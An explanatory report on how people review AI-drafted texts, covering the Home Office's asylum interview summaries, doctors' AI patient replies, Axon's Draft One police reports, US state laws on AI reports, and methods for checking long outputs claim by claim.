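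Public information about the tool remains limited. The government's register of algorithmic tools lists neither it nor its companion, Asylum Policy Search, which summarises information about applicants' home countries. The Home Office says its records "are being completed retrospectively". The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 8 June, upheld the department's refusal to release further information about the pilot evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that by October the ICO was investigating another refusal, about how staff use the tools and what training they receive, and the Chief Inspector was considering an inspection.

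The existing error rates may soon be out of date. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, the department will have to measure the accuracy of its replacement.

### Three errors in an invented interview

Suppose a teacher who belongs to a trade union gives an interview with a 48-page transcript. On page 12 she says that police arrested her at a demonstration on 14 March and released her two days later, unharmed. On page 19 she says that three men in plain clothes beat her outside her school on 2 June. She does not know who they were. She left the country in July. On page 31, when the interviewer asks what her brother does for a living, she says he closed his shop in September because a man kept coming in to ask when she would be back. The man told him they had "a place ready for her".

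The summary dates the teacher's arrest to 14 May. She has submitted a police release paper dated 16 March, which now seems to predate the arrest by two months. A caseworker who trusts the summary may suspect that the paper is forged.

The summary also merges the arrest with the attack in June, stating that the police beat her in custody. She never accused the police of violence, and the separate attack is now missing from her account. If she later repeats that the police did not hurt her, she will seem to be changing her story.

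Finally, the summary leaves out the man in the shop. His visits are the only evidence in the interview that someone was still looking for her after she left, so they are directly relevant to what would happen if she returned.

The caseworker's chance of putting each error right depends on the controls she has:

| Error | What she must consult | Approve-or-reject control | Free editing | References to the transcript |
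|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | Page 12; the release paper should also raise doubts | She can refuse the whole summary | She can correct the month once she finds the error | A link to page 12 shows her the right date |
| Merged events | Pages 12 and 19, read together | She can refuse it, but a new summary may merge the events again | She can separate the two events once she finds the error | Links to both pages help; a link to one supports only half the sentence |
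| Omitted threat | Page 31, which in practice means the whole transcript | She has no visible reason to refuse | She can add the threat only if she already knows about it | No help, because no sentence in the summary mentions it |

Home Office caseworkers can also ignore the summary and work from the transcript, which makes them better placed than benefits caseworkers who see only a finished assessment. But the pilot version had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Caseworkers had to search the transcript for anything they wanted to check, and some said they saved little time as a result.

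### Why omissions are hardest to see

A caseworker is more likely to notice a false statement in a summary than an omission. She may remember the interview differently, or notice that a date conflicts with a document. But checking every sentence of the summary would not lead her to the man in the shop, because the summary doesn't mention him. The documents that Nevada's tool missed posed the same problem.

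A two-page summary of a 48-page interview has to leave out most of what the applicant said, so not every omission is an error. Whether an omission matters depends on the legal questions and the rest of the evidence, so a reviewer can't count the serious ones by looking at the summary. Someone has to read the transcript first, preferably without seeing the summary, and list the facts that could affect the decision.

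The Open Rights Group opinion cites research suggesting that language models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text and that they handle implied meaning poorly. A model might miss a passage like this one because the teacher mentions the man in the middle of the interview, in answer to a question about her brother's work, and "a place ready for her" is only an implied threat.

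The Home Office's marking scheme could pass a summary that omits the threat. Specialists fail a summary if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts. But Illingworth found that a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. A specialist might judge a summary without the threat not useful, but the rules don't require it. The published failure rates may therefore understate the problem of omissions.

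An applicant would be the person most likely to notice that a summary leaves out a threat, but the Home Office does not tell applicants that it uses the AI tool or show them the summaries. Showing them would take time and often an interpreter, and some applicants might add new claims. Still, applicants can already correct the record of the interview itself, so letting them correct the summary would be a modest extension.

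The opinion also suggests replacing the summary with an index that lists, for example, the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. The caseworker would then read the applicant's own words, which would prevent the wrong date and the merged events. But an index could also leave out page 31, and a caseworker who read only the listed paragraphs would then miss the threat.

### Whether the summary affects the decision

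The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make every asylum decision and the tools only assist them. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted.

Alsherif and Deen (2026) reply in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that a human signature does not solve the problem, because the caseworker reads the tool's text before deciding, and that text shapes what she sees. They also say that caseworkers have no duty to check the summary against its source. This is compatible with the minister's answer, because a caseworker can read every page of a transcript without comparing it with the summary. She may also read less carefully where the summary has led her to expect nothing important.

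The legal opinion suggests that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent, because it is hard to see how they would save time if they had to read the whole transcript to confirm each summary. The pilot does not prove this. In 49 minutes, a caseworker can read a 50-page transcript at about a page a minute, and a summary could help her read faster by giving her the outline first. But she would have little time left to check individual statements.

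Working conditions make the suspicion more plausible. In a 2025 survey of caseworkers by the inspectorate, about 84 per cent said senior managers put quantity before quality, and Tuckett reports that the Home Office raised its productivity targets that July. His inspection also found that caseworkers were overlooking relevant facts before the summarisation tool was in general use. Evaluations should therefore compare the tool with what caseworkers actually do without it, which falls short of a perfect reading.

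The Home Office could test this with closed cases. It could remove one important fact from each of several summaries, give caseworkers these summaries with the full transcripts, and count how many caseworkers mention the missing fact in a practice decision. A second group would work from the transcripts alone. If both groups mentioned the fact equally often, the department would have good evidence for its position.

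The Open Rights Group opinion concludes that the Home Office risks breaching its duty to make reasonable inquiries into the tools' accuracy, and that decisions based on faulty summaries may be unlawful because they ignore relevant evidence or rest on mistakes of fact. It also argues that fairness requires the department to tell applicants about the tools and give them the output. The campaign group commissioned the opinion from lawyers who had limited public information to work from, and no court seems to have ruled on the tools as of early December 2026.

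### A comparable tool in the EU

The EU AI Act does not bind the Home Office when it decides British asylum claims. A similar tool used by an asylum authority in an EU country would fall within a listed high-risk area, because Annex III covers systems that help public authorities examine asylum applications. The provider could try to rely on the exception for purely preparatory tasks, which the Act's recitals illustrate with tools for indexing, searching and translating files. That argument is weaker for a tool that selects which parts of an applicant's story the caseworker reads first, so the tool would probably be high-risk.

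Once the high-risk rules applied to the authority, it would have to tell applicants that it was using the system. The teacher could then use the GDPR to ask for a copy of her summary. If she received it before the decision, she could point out that it left out the man in the shop.

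## AI drafts of patient messages and police reports

Doctors who answer patients with AI-written drafts can change any word before sending, and so can police officers who file AI-written reports. The lack of an edit function therefore can't explain the errors that remain in their work, though it might explain why a caseworker who can only approve or reject a text lets an error through.

### Doctors and four faulty drafts

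Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal. Over 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

In a 2025 simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

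In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI drafts of patient messages. On average, a doctor missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts, and each error was missed by at least 13 doctors. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one message with an error.

Between 35 and 45 per cent of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 65 per cent missed each error, so at least four doctors must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A manager who counted edits would have mistaken those doctors for careful reviewers.

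The errors called for different kinds of checking. A doctor can compare a medicine's name with the patient's record. But the reply about the stomach bug could be sound advice for that illness, so the doctor can find the error only by reading the parent's message and making her own diagnosis. The draft makes it seem that this has already been done. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged this case.

In a survey afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 per cent thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a more accurate system could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

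The study was small, and the patients were fictitious. A tired doctor can also miss a blood clot when writing her own reply. The study can't show whether the doctors would have made fewer mistakes that way, because all of them worked with AI drafts.

### What clinicians do with real drafts

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) examined the software logs of 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. These professionals used 19.4 per cent of the AI-drafted replies to patients. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered, so it added to what staff had to read.

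*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots it describes, few clinicians adopted the drafts, nearly all drafts needed editing, and time savings were inconsistent. The doctors in Biro's study, who were asked to review and edit drafts, may therefore have relied on them more than they would at work. However, low use doesn't show how many errors remain in the drafts clinicians send, because a doctor may discard one draft for sounding cold and still send another that names the wrong medicine.

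Correcting a draft also takes time. Dartmouth's announcement *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the university and its affiliated health system. They analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. A doctor whose employer bought the tool to save time has a reason not to check its drafts too closely.

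### Why a fluent draft gets less checking

A doctor who writes her own reply to a patient has to decide what each sentence should say. When she reviews a fluent AI draft, she has to make a decision only where something looks wrong, and a false sentence may look fine. If she checks 4 of the draft's 40 sentences against the record, and the one false sentence doesn't stand out, she has a one in ten chance of checking it. In rough notes, a gap or an odd phrase might have led her to the error.

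It is plausible but unproven that confident language makes people trust an AI output more than it deserves. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises this concern but identified no studies that tested it directly.

The review's clearest experimental evidence on automation bias comes from a study of mammogram readings, which involve almost no prose. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers.

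People can evidently rely heavily on a short label once it has been right a few times. The doctors in Biro's study saw fluent text and a run of good drafts together, so the results can't show which of the two led them to rely on the drafts. An experiment could put the same false statement into a polished draft and into rough notes, and count how many readers correct it in each. If equal numbers corrected it, making drafts less polished would not help.

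### Social workers' notes

Social workers also edit AI drafts before signing them, and the practice is spreading quickly. CARE reports that 85 British local authorities use AI transcription tools in social care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed social workers and managers in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr.

The institute, as quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, found that social workers take full responsibility for the tools' output but disagree about how reliable it is and what a "human in the loop" should do. This disagreement may help explain why some check the output for an hour and others for minutes. Local authorities may not notice the difference because, as Eichler (2026) reports in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, they prioritise efficiency over outcomes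 for people when they evaluate the tools.

Interviews can't measure how many errors social workers miss, but they do show that people given the same editing window can understand the job differently. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) writes for the institute that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people, but that this depends on robust regulation, testing and guidance.

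### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that drafts police reports. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and the software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can request a draft. She selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and she can type or dictate notes.

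A language model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person, so the officer reads an account of her own actions that she did not write.

The draft relies on what people said during the incident, because the model does not process the video. So Axon advises officers to describe aloud what they see and repeat what people tell them. Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, thinks this makes reports more accurate, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

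The microphone also picks up speech that has nothing to do with the incident. In Heber City, Utah, a draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A sergeant quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) said this taught the department how important it is to correct the drafts. A line from a thriller about someone having a gun would be harder to catch than the frog, because it would be plausible in a police report.

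### What prompts the officer to review

Draft One has four main prompts for review. The police agency decides whether to use the second and third:

- **Placeholders.** Where the audio lacks information, the draft contains a bracketed "INSERT" statement. The officer can't submit the report until she has replaced or deleted it.
- **Obvious errors.** The software adds absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and the officer must remove them.
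- **Minimum changes.** The officer must change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words, depending on the agency's setting. The agency can also make this a recommendation.
- **A signed statement.** The officer types her name under a declaration that she has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches her recollection and is willing to testify to its accuracy.

The squirrels resemble the planted errors that data protection regulators recommend, but they are an easier test because an officer can spot them without consulting any evidence. The errors that matter are plausible, and an officer who deletes every squirrel could still miss them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, gives the example of a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that they are listening. A draft might present this as agreement, or even as a confession.

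The minimum-change rule has the same weakness as counting the doctors' edits. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, so with a 400-word draft and a 10 per cent threshold, an officer could comply by moving a couple of sentences. The rule also requires her to change a draft that is already accurate.

Checking a draft against the evidence is easier in Draft One than in the Home Office's pilot, because the transcript and recording appear beside the text and the officer was at the scene. But people in a newly created user role can't view the video unless an administrator allows it, although they can read transcripts and generate drafts. An officer in that role would be checking the draft against a transcript that contains the same misheard words.

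By default, Draft One does not write reports about felonies or incidents that ended in an arrest. This may be the strongest safeguard because it doesn't depend on the officer's attention. Agencies can lift the restriction, and an officer can get around it by entering a different type of incident, but the log records that she did.

How much time officers save is disputed. Daily Press reports that a 2024 University of South Carolina study found no effect on report-writing time, while a 2025 follow-up found that officers and supervisors saw improvements in time and quality.

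### The missing first draft

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Axon's Draft One, based on police records and the company's manuals. It found that the tool kept no version of a draft once the officer had copied the text into her report and closed the window. The logs recorded that she had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what she had changed.

A police report drafted with AI might say that a man "made a threatening gesture". The AI may have written this and the officer left it in, the officer may have added it, or the AI may have written that he waved and the officer corrected it. The final report looks the same in all three cases, so a judge can't tell whether the sentence shows no review, an invention by the officer or careful review.

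Axon made this choice deliberately. Its product manager for generative AI told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police agencies and prosecutors. Another Axon manager compared Draft One with a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types. EFF replied that a typed report has one author, but a Draft One report is written first by a company's software and then by an officer. EFF has the better argument, because the differences between the AI's draft and the officer's final text are a record of her oversight, whereas drafts she wrote herself would show only how she changed her mind.

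Recording edits was also technically possible. Axon (2025) describes using a language model to summarise officers' edits and remove personal data, and Axon keeps the resulting insights indefinitely. The company could therefore study corrections that police chiefs had no record of.

Axon had not answered EFF's request for clarification when the investigation was published, but it has since added an option to keep original drafts. Axon scheduled the option for December 2025 in response to new laws. The option, described in the May 2026 guide, is off by default and available only in the United States. It saves the draft as the officer first saw it. It does not save the officer's later edits, but an agency can identify them by comparing the draft with the final report.

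A remaining gap is that Draft One does not store the notes an officer types or dictates before it writes the draft. If an officer dictates that a man raised his fist, that detail will appear in a saved draft labelled as AI-generated. A lawyer who can't find it in the transcript won't know whether the officer supplied it or the model fabricated it. Keeping the notes would show which happened, and would preserve what the officer remembered before reading the AI's version.

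### The laws of California and Utah

Utah and California both have laws in force on AI-written police reports. The table draws on the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and on the text of *California SB 524* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

| | Utah, Senate Bill 180 | California, Senate Bill 524 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
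| Disclosure | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | The name of each AI program, and a set sentence stating that AI wrote all or part of the report |
| Signature | The author certifies having read and reviewed the report for accuracy | The officer verifies having reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it for as long as the final report |
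| Audit trail | None required | Who used the AI, and which footage they used |

KVPR (2025), a Californian radio station, reported that the disclosure must appear at the bottom of each page, but the enacted text also allows it in the body of the report. Disclosure also makes the reports easier to find. EFF found that the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could identify over 3,000 Draft One reports by searching for its own disclosure text, while police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce a list.

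California requires more of the officer who signs than Utah does, because she must vouch for the facts as well as for having read the report. Axon's standard declaration refers to her recollection, so a Californian agency would be wise to write its own, which Axon allows. But a doctor who sent a faulty message in Biro's simulation could have signed either state's certificate in good faith. Neither law specifies how an officer should check a draft or how much time she should have for it.

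The duty to keep the first draft is therefore the most useful part of the Californian law, because outsiders can test an officer's signature by comparing the signed report with the draft. The law also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This should make it harder for a defence lawyer to present an ordinary correction as a change of story, and it gives officers less reason to leave the AI's wording alone.

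As introduced, a second Utah bill would have made agencies publish whether they require review settings such as minimum editing and obvious errors, leave them unused or let staff turn them off (Utah Legislature, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments*, 2026). The state Senate passed the bill 28 to 0 in February 2026. It apparently never passed the House, and the Senate filed it away on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

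Some prosecutors have set their own conditions. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced that for now it would not accept police narratives written with AI's help. In Wayne County, Michigan, prosecutor Kym Worthy warned police chiefs that AI errors can jeopardise court cases, and by October 2026 she was working on a county policy. Prosecutors can enforce such rules more easily than most regulators because police need them to accept their reports, but King County's ban depends on officers admitting that they used AI.

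### Using saved drafts to test reviewers

A police agency that keeps the original AI drafts can measure how well its officers correct real errors, without planting errors as a test. A sergeant could take 50 reports, compare each original draft with the recording and list the factual errors. If she found 40, and 28 of them were still in the final reports, the officers would have corrected 12, or 30 per cent. Without the drafts, she would find only the 28 remaining errors, and she wouldn't know whether the AI or the officers had made them.

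The estimate covers only errors that the sergeant can find from the recording. It is also weak evidence about any single report, because an officer who changed nothing may have checked every sentence and found the draft accurate, or may not have read it.

Hospitals and local authorities could run the same test on messages and care notes. The AI Act's logging duty does not expressly require a deployer to keep the original draft for this purpose. An organisation in the EU would therefore have to arrange with the vendor to keep it, within data protection law's limits on keeping personal data.

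### Which of these tools would be high-risk in the EU

These tools would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act if they only draft text. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence and assessing a person's risk of offending, but not writing up an incident. Draft One could come closer to a listed use if Axon intended it to judge whether a witness was credible.

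For health care, the list includes systems that triage emergency patients. A tool for answering routine messages does not do this, but it could still be high-risk as a medical device if its maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment and it needs an outside assessment before sale. A transcription tool for social workers would probably become high-risk if it also evaluated whether someone qualifies for public benefits or services, as the system in the benefits office does.

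The findings on doctors, social workers and police officers therefore apply to the benefits office only by analogy, and they may overstate how well a caseworker would catch errors. Police officers and social workers can check a draft against their memory of the incident or visit, but a caseworker who has never met the applicant can check a ten-page assessment only against the documents in the file.

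## Reviewing a long output claim by claim

Suppose the benefits office's AI system writes a report containing 40 claims, and each claim has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are correct is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent.

A caseworker who can only approve or reject each report, and approves them all, will pass at least one error in 55 per cent of reports. If she could recognise the faulty reports and rejected them, she would usually discard 39 sound claims with each one, because about two-thirds of faulty reports contain a single false claim.

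Suppose she reviews each claim separately and catches 60 per cent of the false ones. Her review reduces the chance that a given claim is false from 2 to 0.8 per cent, and about 73 per cent of reports (0.992⁴⁰) end up free of error. This assumes that she corrects every error she catches and leaves the true claims unchanged.

A reviewer who spends 1.5 minutes on each of a report's 40 claims needs an hour for a full review. If the decision depends on only eight claims, such as the applicant's income, savings and rent, she can check those in 12 minutes. Checking only these raises the share of reports with no errors from just 45 to 49 per cent, but it cuts the share with an error in a decisive claim from 15 to 6 per cent. The other 32 claims go into the file unchecked. They could include a false warning of suicidal thoughts, so the list of claims to check should also cover those that could harm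 the applicant later, even if they don't affect this decision.

Real errors are not independent, because several claims often rest on the same document. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) makes this point about pages from one document and statements from one account. Suppose the 40 claims come from ten letters, four from each, and the system misreads 2 per cent of letters, getting all four claims wrong each time. Each claim still has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, but about 82 per cent of reports (0.98¹⁰) now contain no error, and the faulty ones usually contain four. A caseworker who finds one of the four can find the rest quickly if the screen shows which claims came from the same letter.

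### Splitting the text and attaching evidence

Claim-level review has seven steps. Software splits the text into claims, restores any context they have lost, attaches evidence to each, and ranks them by consequence and uncertainty. The reviewer then accepts, corrects or removes each claim. Finally, the software reassembles the text and logs what happened.

Researchers developed claim splitting to measure the accuracy of language models. Min, Krishna and colleagues published an early and influential method, FActScore, in 2023, and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) still cites it. FActScore breaks a long text into "atomic" facts and calculates the share that a reliable source supports. It checks only the facts that the text includes, so a text can get a perfect score even if it leaves out every awkward fact.

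Current models split some kinds of text into separate claims very reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers, mostly about science, geography or people's lives. One claim misstated the original answer, and another 13 (3.2 per cent) made no sense without the surrounding text. At that rate, a 40-claim report would contain about one claim that the caseworker couldn't check until someone restored its context.

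Splitting can also miss claims. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) report that their tool recovered 88 per cent of the claims that people had marked by hand. It recovered 62 per cent of a second set, produced by an older language model, though errors in that set may explain part of the gap. A missed claim never appears on the reviewer's list, so the screen should keep the full text visible and mark any passage that produced no claims.

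A less obvious fault is that a claim can change meaning when the software extracts it. *ElementCheck* (2026) warns of this "semantic drift" and of splitting sentences so finely that a claim loses the context needed to check it. Suppose a doctor's letter says that the applicant can work part-time if her employer provides a special chair, and the report repeats this correctly. If the software extracts only "The applicant can work part-time", the caseworker may find the letter and accept the claim, even though the doctor made it conditional on the chair. *ElementCheck* proposes splitting a sentence further only when that is necessary to check it. A simpler safeguard is to show the original sentence beside the claim.

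The next step is to attach evidence. Lonkar recommends giving the reviewer a compact packet for each fact, containing the exact words in the source, their location, any rule the software used to convert them, the software's confidence and the result of any consistency check. If a payslip shows "€1,250 per quarter" and the report lists the applicant's income as €1,250 a month, the packet should include both the original words and the converted figure. The caseworker can then see that the system read the number correctly but misread the period.

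Some claims have no matching sentence in the file because the system calculated them. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, describe a chatbot that told a manager that 31.30 per cent of users left an online shop before checkout. The manager could not tell whether this meant all visitors or only those who had put something in their cart, and the chatbot's evidence was computer code. Their tool shows the calculation steps when the user points at the number. A benefits report that states an applicant's average income likewise needs to show the months, the payments and the sum.

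*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues that interfaces should show how a source supports a claim, not only whether it does. An appointment log directly supports "The applicant missed two appointments", but it is at most weak evidence that the applicant is "unlikely to cooperate". If the screen shows the same green tick next to both claims, the inference looks as well established as the fact.

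### Deciding which claims to check first

Some errors have much worse consequences than others. Lonkar contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph with a change from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00. An average accuracy score could hide the second error, so Lonkar would set a separate limit on errors in critical facts, which good results elsewhere could not offset. The city could list its critical facts before introducing the system, and the software would put them at the top of every review.

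Uncertainty is harder to measure, but *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, describes two ways to detect it. One is to ask the model the same question several times. If it gives one answer seven times, a second twice and a third once, it is probably unsure. The other is to compare the claim with a reference document. Repeating the question requires no document, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time.

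Automated checkers can make such comparisons and judge the severity of errors. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a model extracts claims from AI-written scientific papers, labels each as supported, neutral or contradictory, and grades contradictions as major or minor. A second AI agent then checks the contradictory claims against the original paper, its code and its data tables. Because the second agent checks only those claims, it removes false alarms with little extra work but can't catch errors that the first model labelled as supported.

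Tests of checkers often give encouraging results under easy conditions. In *CitePrism*, Mahesh, Gowda and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that judges whether each reference in a manuscript is relevant where it is cited. The tool flagged every reference that people had labelled irrelevant, along with some relevant ones. But the test covered only 104 references in one engineering manuscript, and the tool's overall agreement with the human labels was moderate.

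*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 checked 605 sentences about fictional companies. The model flagged all 104 sentences that contradicted or went beyond the source documents, but also wrongly flagged 19 of the 501 sound ones. The researchers had inserted the faulty statements deliberately, and such errors may be easier to detect than those a model makes on its own.

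### Correcting, reassembling and logging

Besides accepting, correcting or removing a claim, the caseworker needs a way to refer it to someone else if the evidence conflicts.

The software can also require her to form her own view first. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents, such as scientific papers or grant proposals, that requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they see the AI's. It then shows both side by side, highlights the differences and links the AI's reasons to excerpts from the document. Its developers demonstrated it on one paper but did not test whether it makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI advice.

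In the invented example, the caseworker could first answer eight questions about the decisive facts. If she records the applicant's rent as €700 and the report lists it as €900, she knows exactly where to look. However, she would have to read the relevant documents before answering, so the check would take longer than 12 minutes.

Putting the corrected claims back together can introduce new errors. If the caseworker removes the claim about missed appointments, the software should show her any conclusion that depended on it. It should not rewrite the report freely, because then she would have to check the new sentences too. After the last correction, she should read the whole report, since 40 accurate claims can together give a false impression.

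The log should record each claim, the evidence shown, the reviewer's action and the final wording. Lonkar would also record the time taken, a code for the reason and any later correction. These records distinguish claims the caseworker accepted from those she never opened, unless the software marks every claim as accepted by default.

### Filtering out uncertain claims

Software can also delete uncertain claims before a reviewer sees the text. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains a statistical way to do this, which Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024. The system gives every claim a confidence score. People check all the claims in a set of past reports, and for each report the developers find the lowest cut-off score that would remove every false claim. A report needs a high cut-off if any of its false claims has a high score.

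Suppose the developers have 99 past reports and want 90 per cent of new reports to be free of error. They sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest, take the 90th, and delete any claim in a new report that scores below it. In general, with *n* past reports and a tolerated failure rate of α, they take the cut-off at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that the 90 per cent target applies to whole reports. This means a filtered report has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing no false claims, which is a much stronger guarantee than 90 per cent of its claims being true. In the invented example, filtering would beat the caseworker's 73 per cent without taking any of her time.

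But the filter deletes true claims along with false ones, and even an empty report would meet the target. A deleted claim might be the one that entitles the applicant to help. A benefits office should therefore send low-scoring claims to the caseworker for checking instead of deleting them. She then knows that they exist, although the statistical guarantee no longer holds if she puts some of them back.

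The guarantee also requires that new reports resemble the past ones and that the people who checked the past reports judged them correctly. Even then, it holds only on average, so the filter could work well for ordinary applicants and badly for those with an unusual pension. Cherian and colleagues extended the method in 2024 to give guarantees for different subgroups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the cut-off to each request.

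*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that the filter's effectiveness depends critically on how the system assigns confidence scores to claims. If false claims score as high as true ones, the filter can meet its factuality guarantee only by deleting most of the report.

### Whether the tools help people find errors

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of evidence that a screen could show beside a claim. They asked 162 members of the public to check AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right.

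| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers accepted (about 70% were right) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are rough calculations from the average accuracy and acceptance rates. Overall accuracy ranged from 81 to 86 per cent and did not differ significantly between the three groups. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would therefore miss the main result, that people with AI explanations accepted most of the errors. Their overall accuracy was similar because they also accepted nearly all the right answers.

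The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. When an answer combined information from several parts of the article, people given passages seemed less accurate than people given the full text, although the difference could be due to chance. A caseworker should be able to open the whole document from the passage.

At the speeds in this study, checking 40 claims would take about 22 minutes with passages and half an hour with the full article. A benefits file is usually longer and messier than a news article, so the hour in the invented example is not excessive.

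Highlighting suspect sentences can also help reviewers. Kamei and colleagues asked 12 people quiz questions about AI-written answers, with the source documents available. Accuracy was 78.1 per cent without highlights, 84.4 per cent when one colour marked suspect sentences, and 87.5 per cent when different colours separated contradictions from unsupported statements. Adding written explanations gave 86.9 per cent. Participants ranked the version with explanations as the most useful, although it produced no measurable gain over the colours alone. A city that chose a tool based on staff preference might therefore pay for explanations that don't improve accuracy.

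Wrong highlights may hurt performance. In a further test, participants scored 90.0 per cent when the labels were unaltered and 78.6 per cent when the researchers had switched them. The two sets of questions differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

Source links have some of the best results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones, though it cautions that broken links or poor sources presumably would not help. Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each. Links to the steps of a calculation made correct claims seem more accurate than no explanation did, and incorrect claims seem less accurate than computer code or no explanation did. These participants rated claims but did not have to correct a report.

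An older study, *Beyond the Chat* (2023), measured what people left in a text. Its 35 participants edited emails for a fictional travel agency with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest some false information. Without help checking the edits, participants kept out 23.4 per cent of the false ones. When the tool warned them about new information and offered searches to verify it, they kept out 43.5 per cent. A separate audit of the finished email raised the share prevented or detected to 73 per cent. If those rates applied to the 40-claim report, about 54, 63 and 81 per cent of reports would be free of error. The audit therefore seems at least as valuable as the warnings, although it takes more time.

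*PaperTrail* produced the least favourable result. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to edit AI-written texts of about 300 words. With the tool, participants saw a list of claims, the evidence for each, and claims from the source papers that the AI had left out. The ordinary version showed only links to source passages. The tool lowered participants' trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they changed no more of the text than with the ordinary version, and they found the tool harder to use.

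The study measured how many words people changed, so it can't show whether they corrected more errors, since changing a single word can fix a serious mistake. Still, the result is a reason not to treat suspicion as oversight. Participants had about 20 minutes for each text and a lot of information on the screen, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues think the effort of using that information may have left less time for editing.

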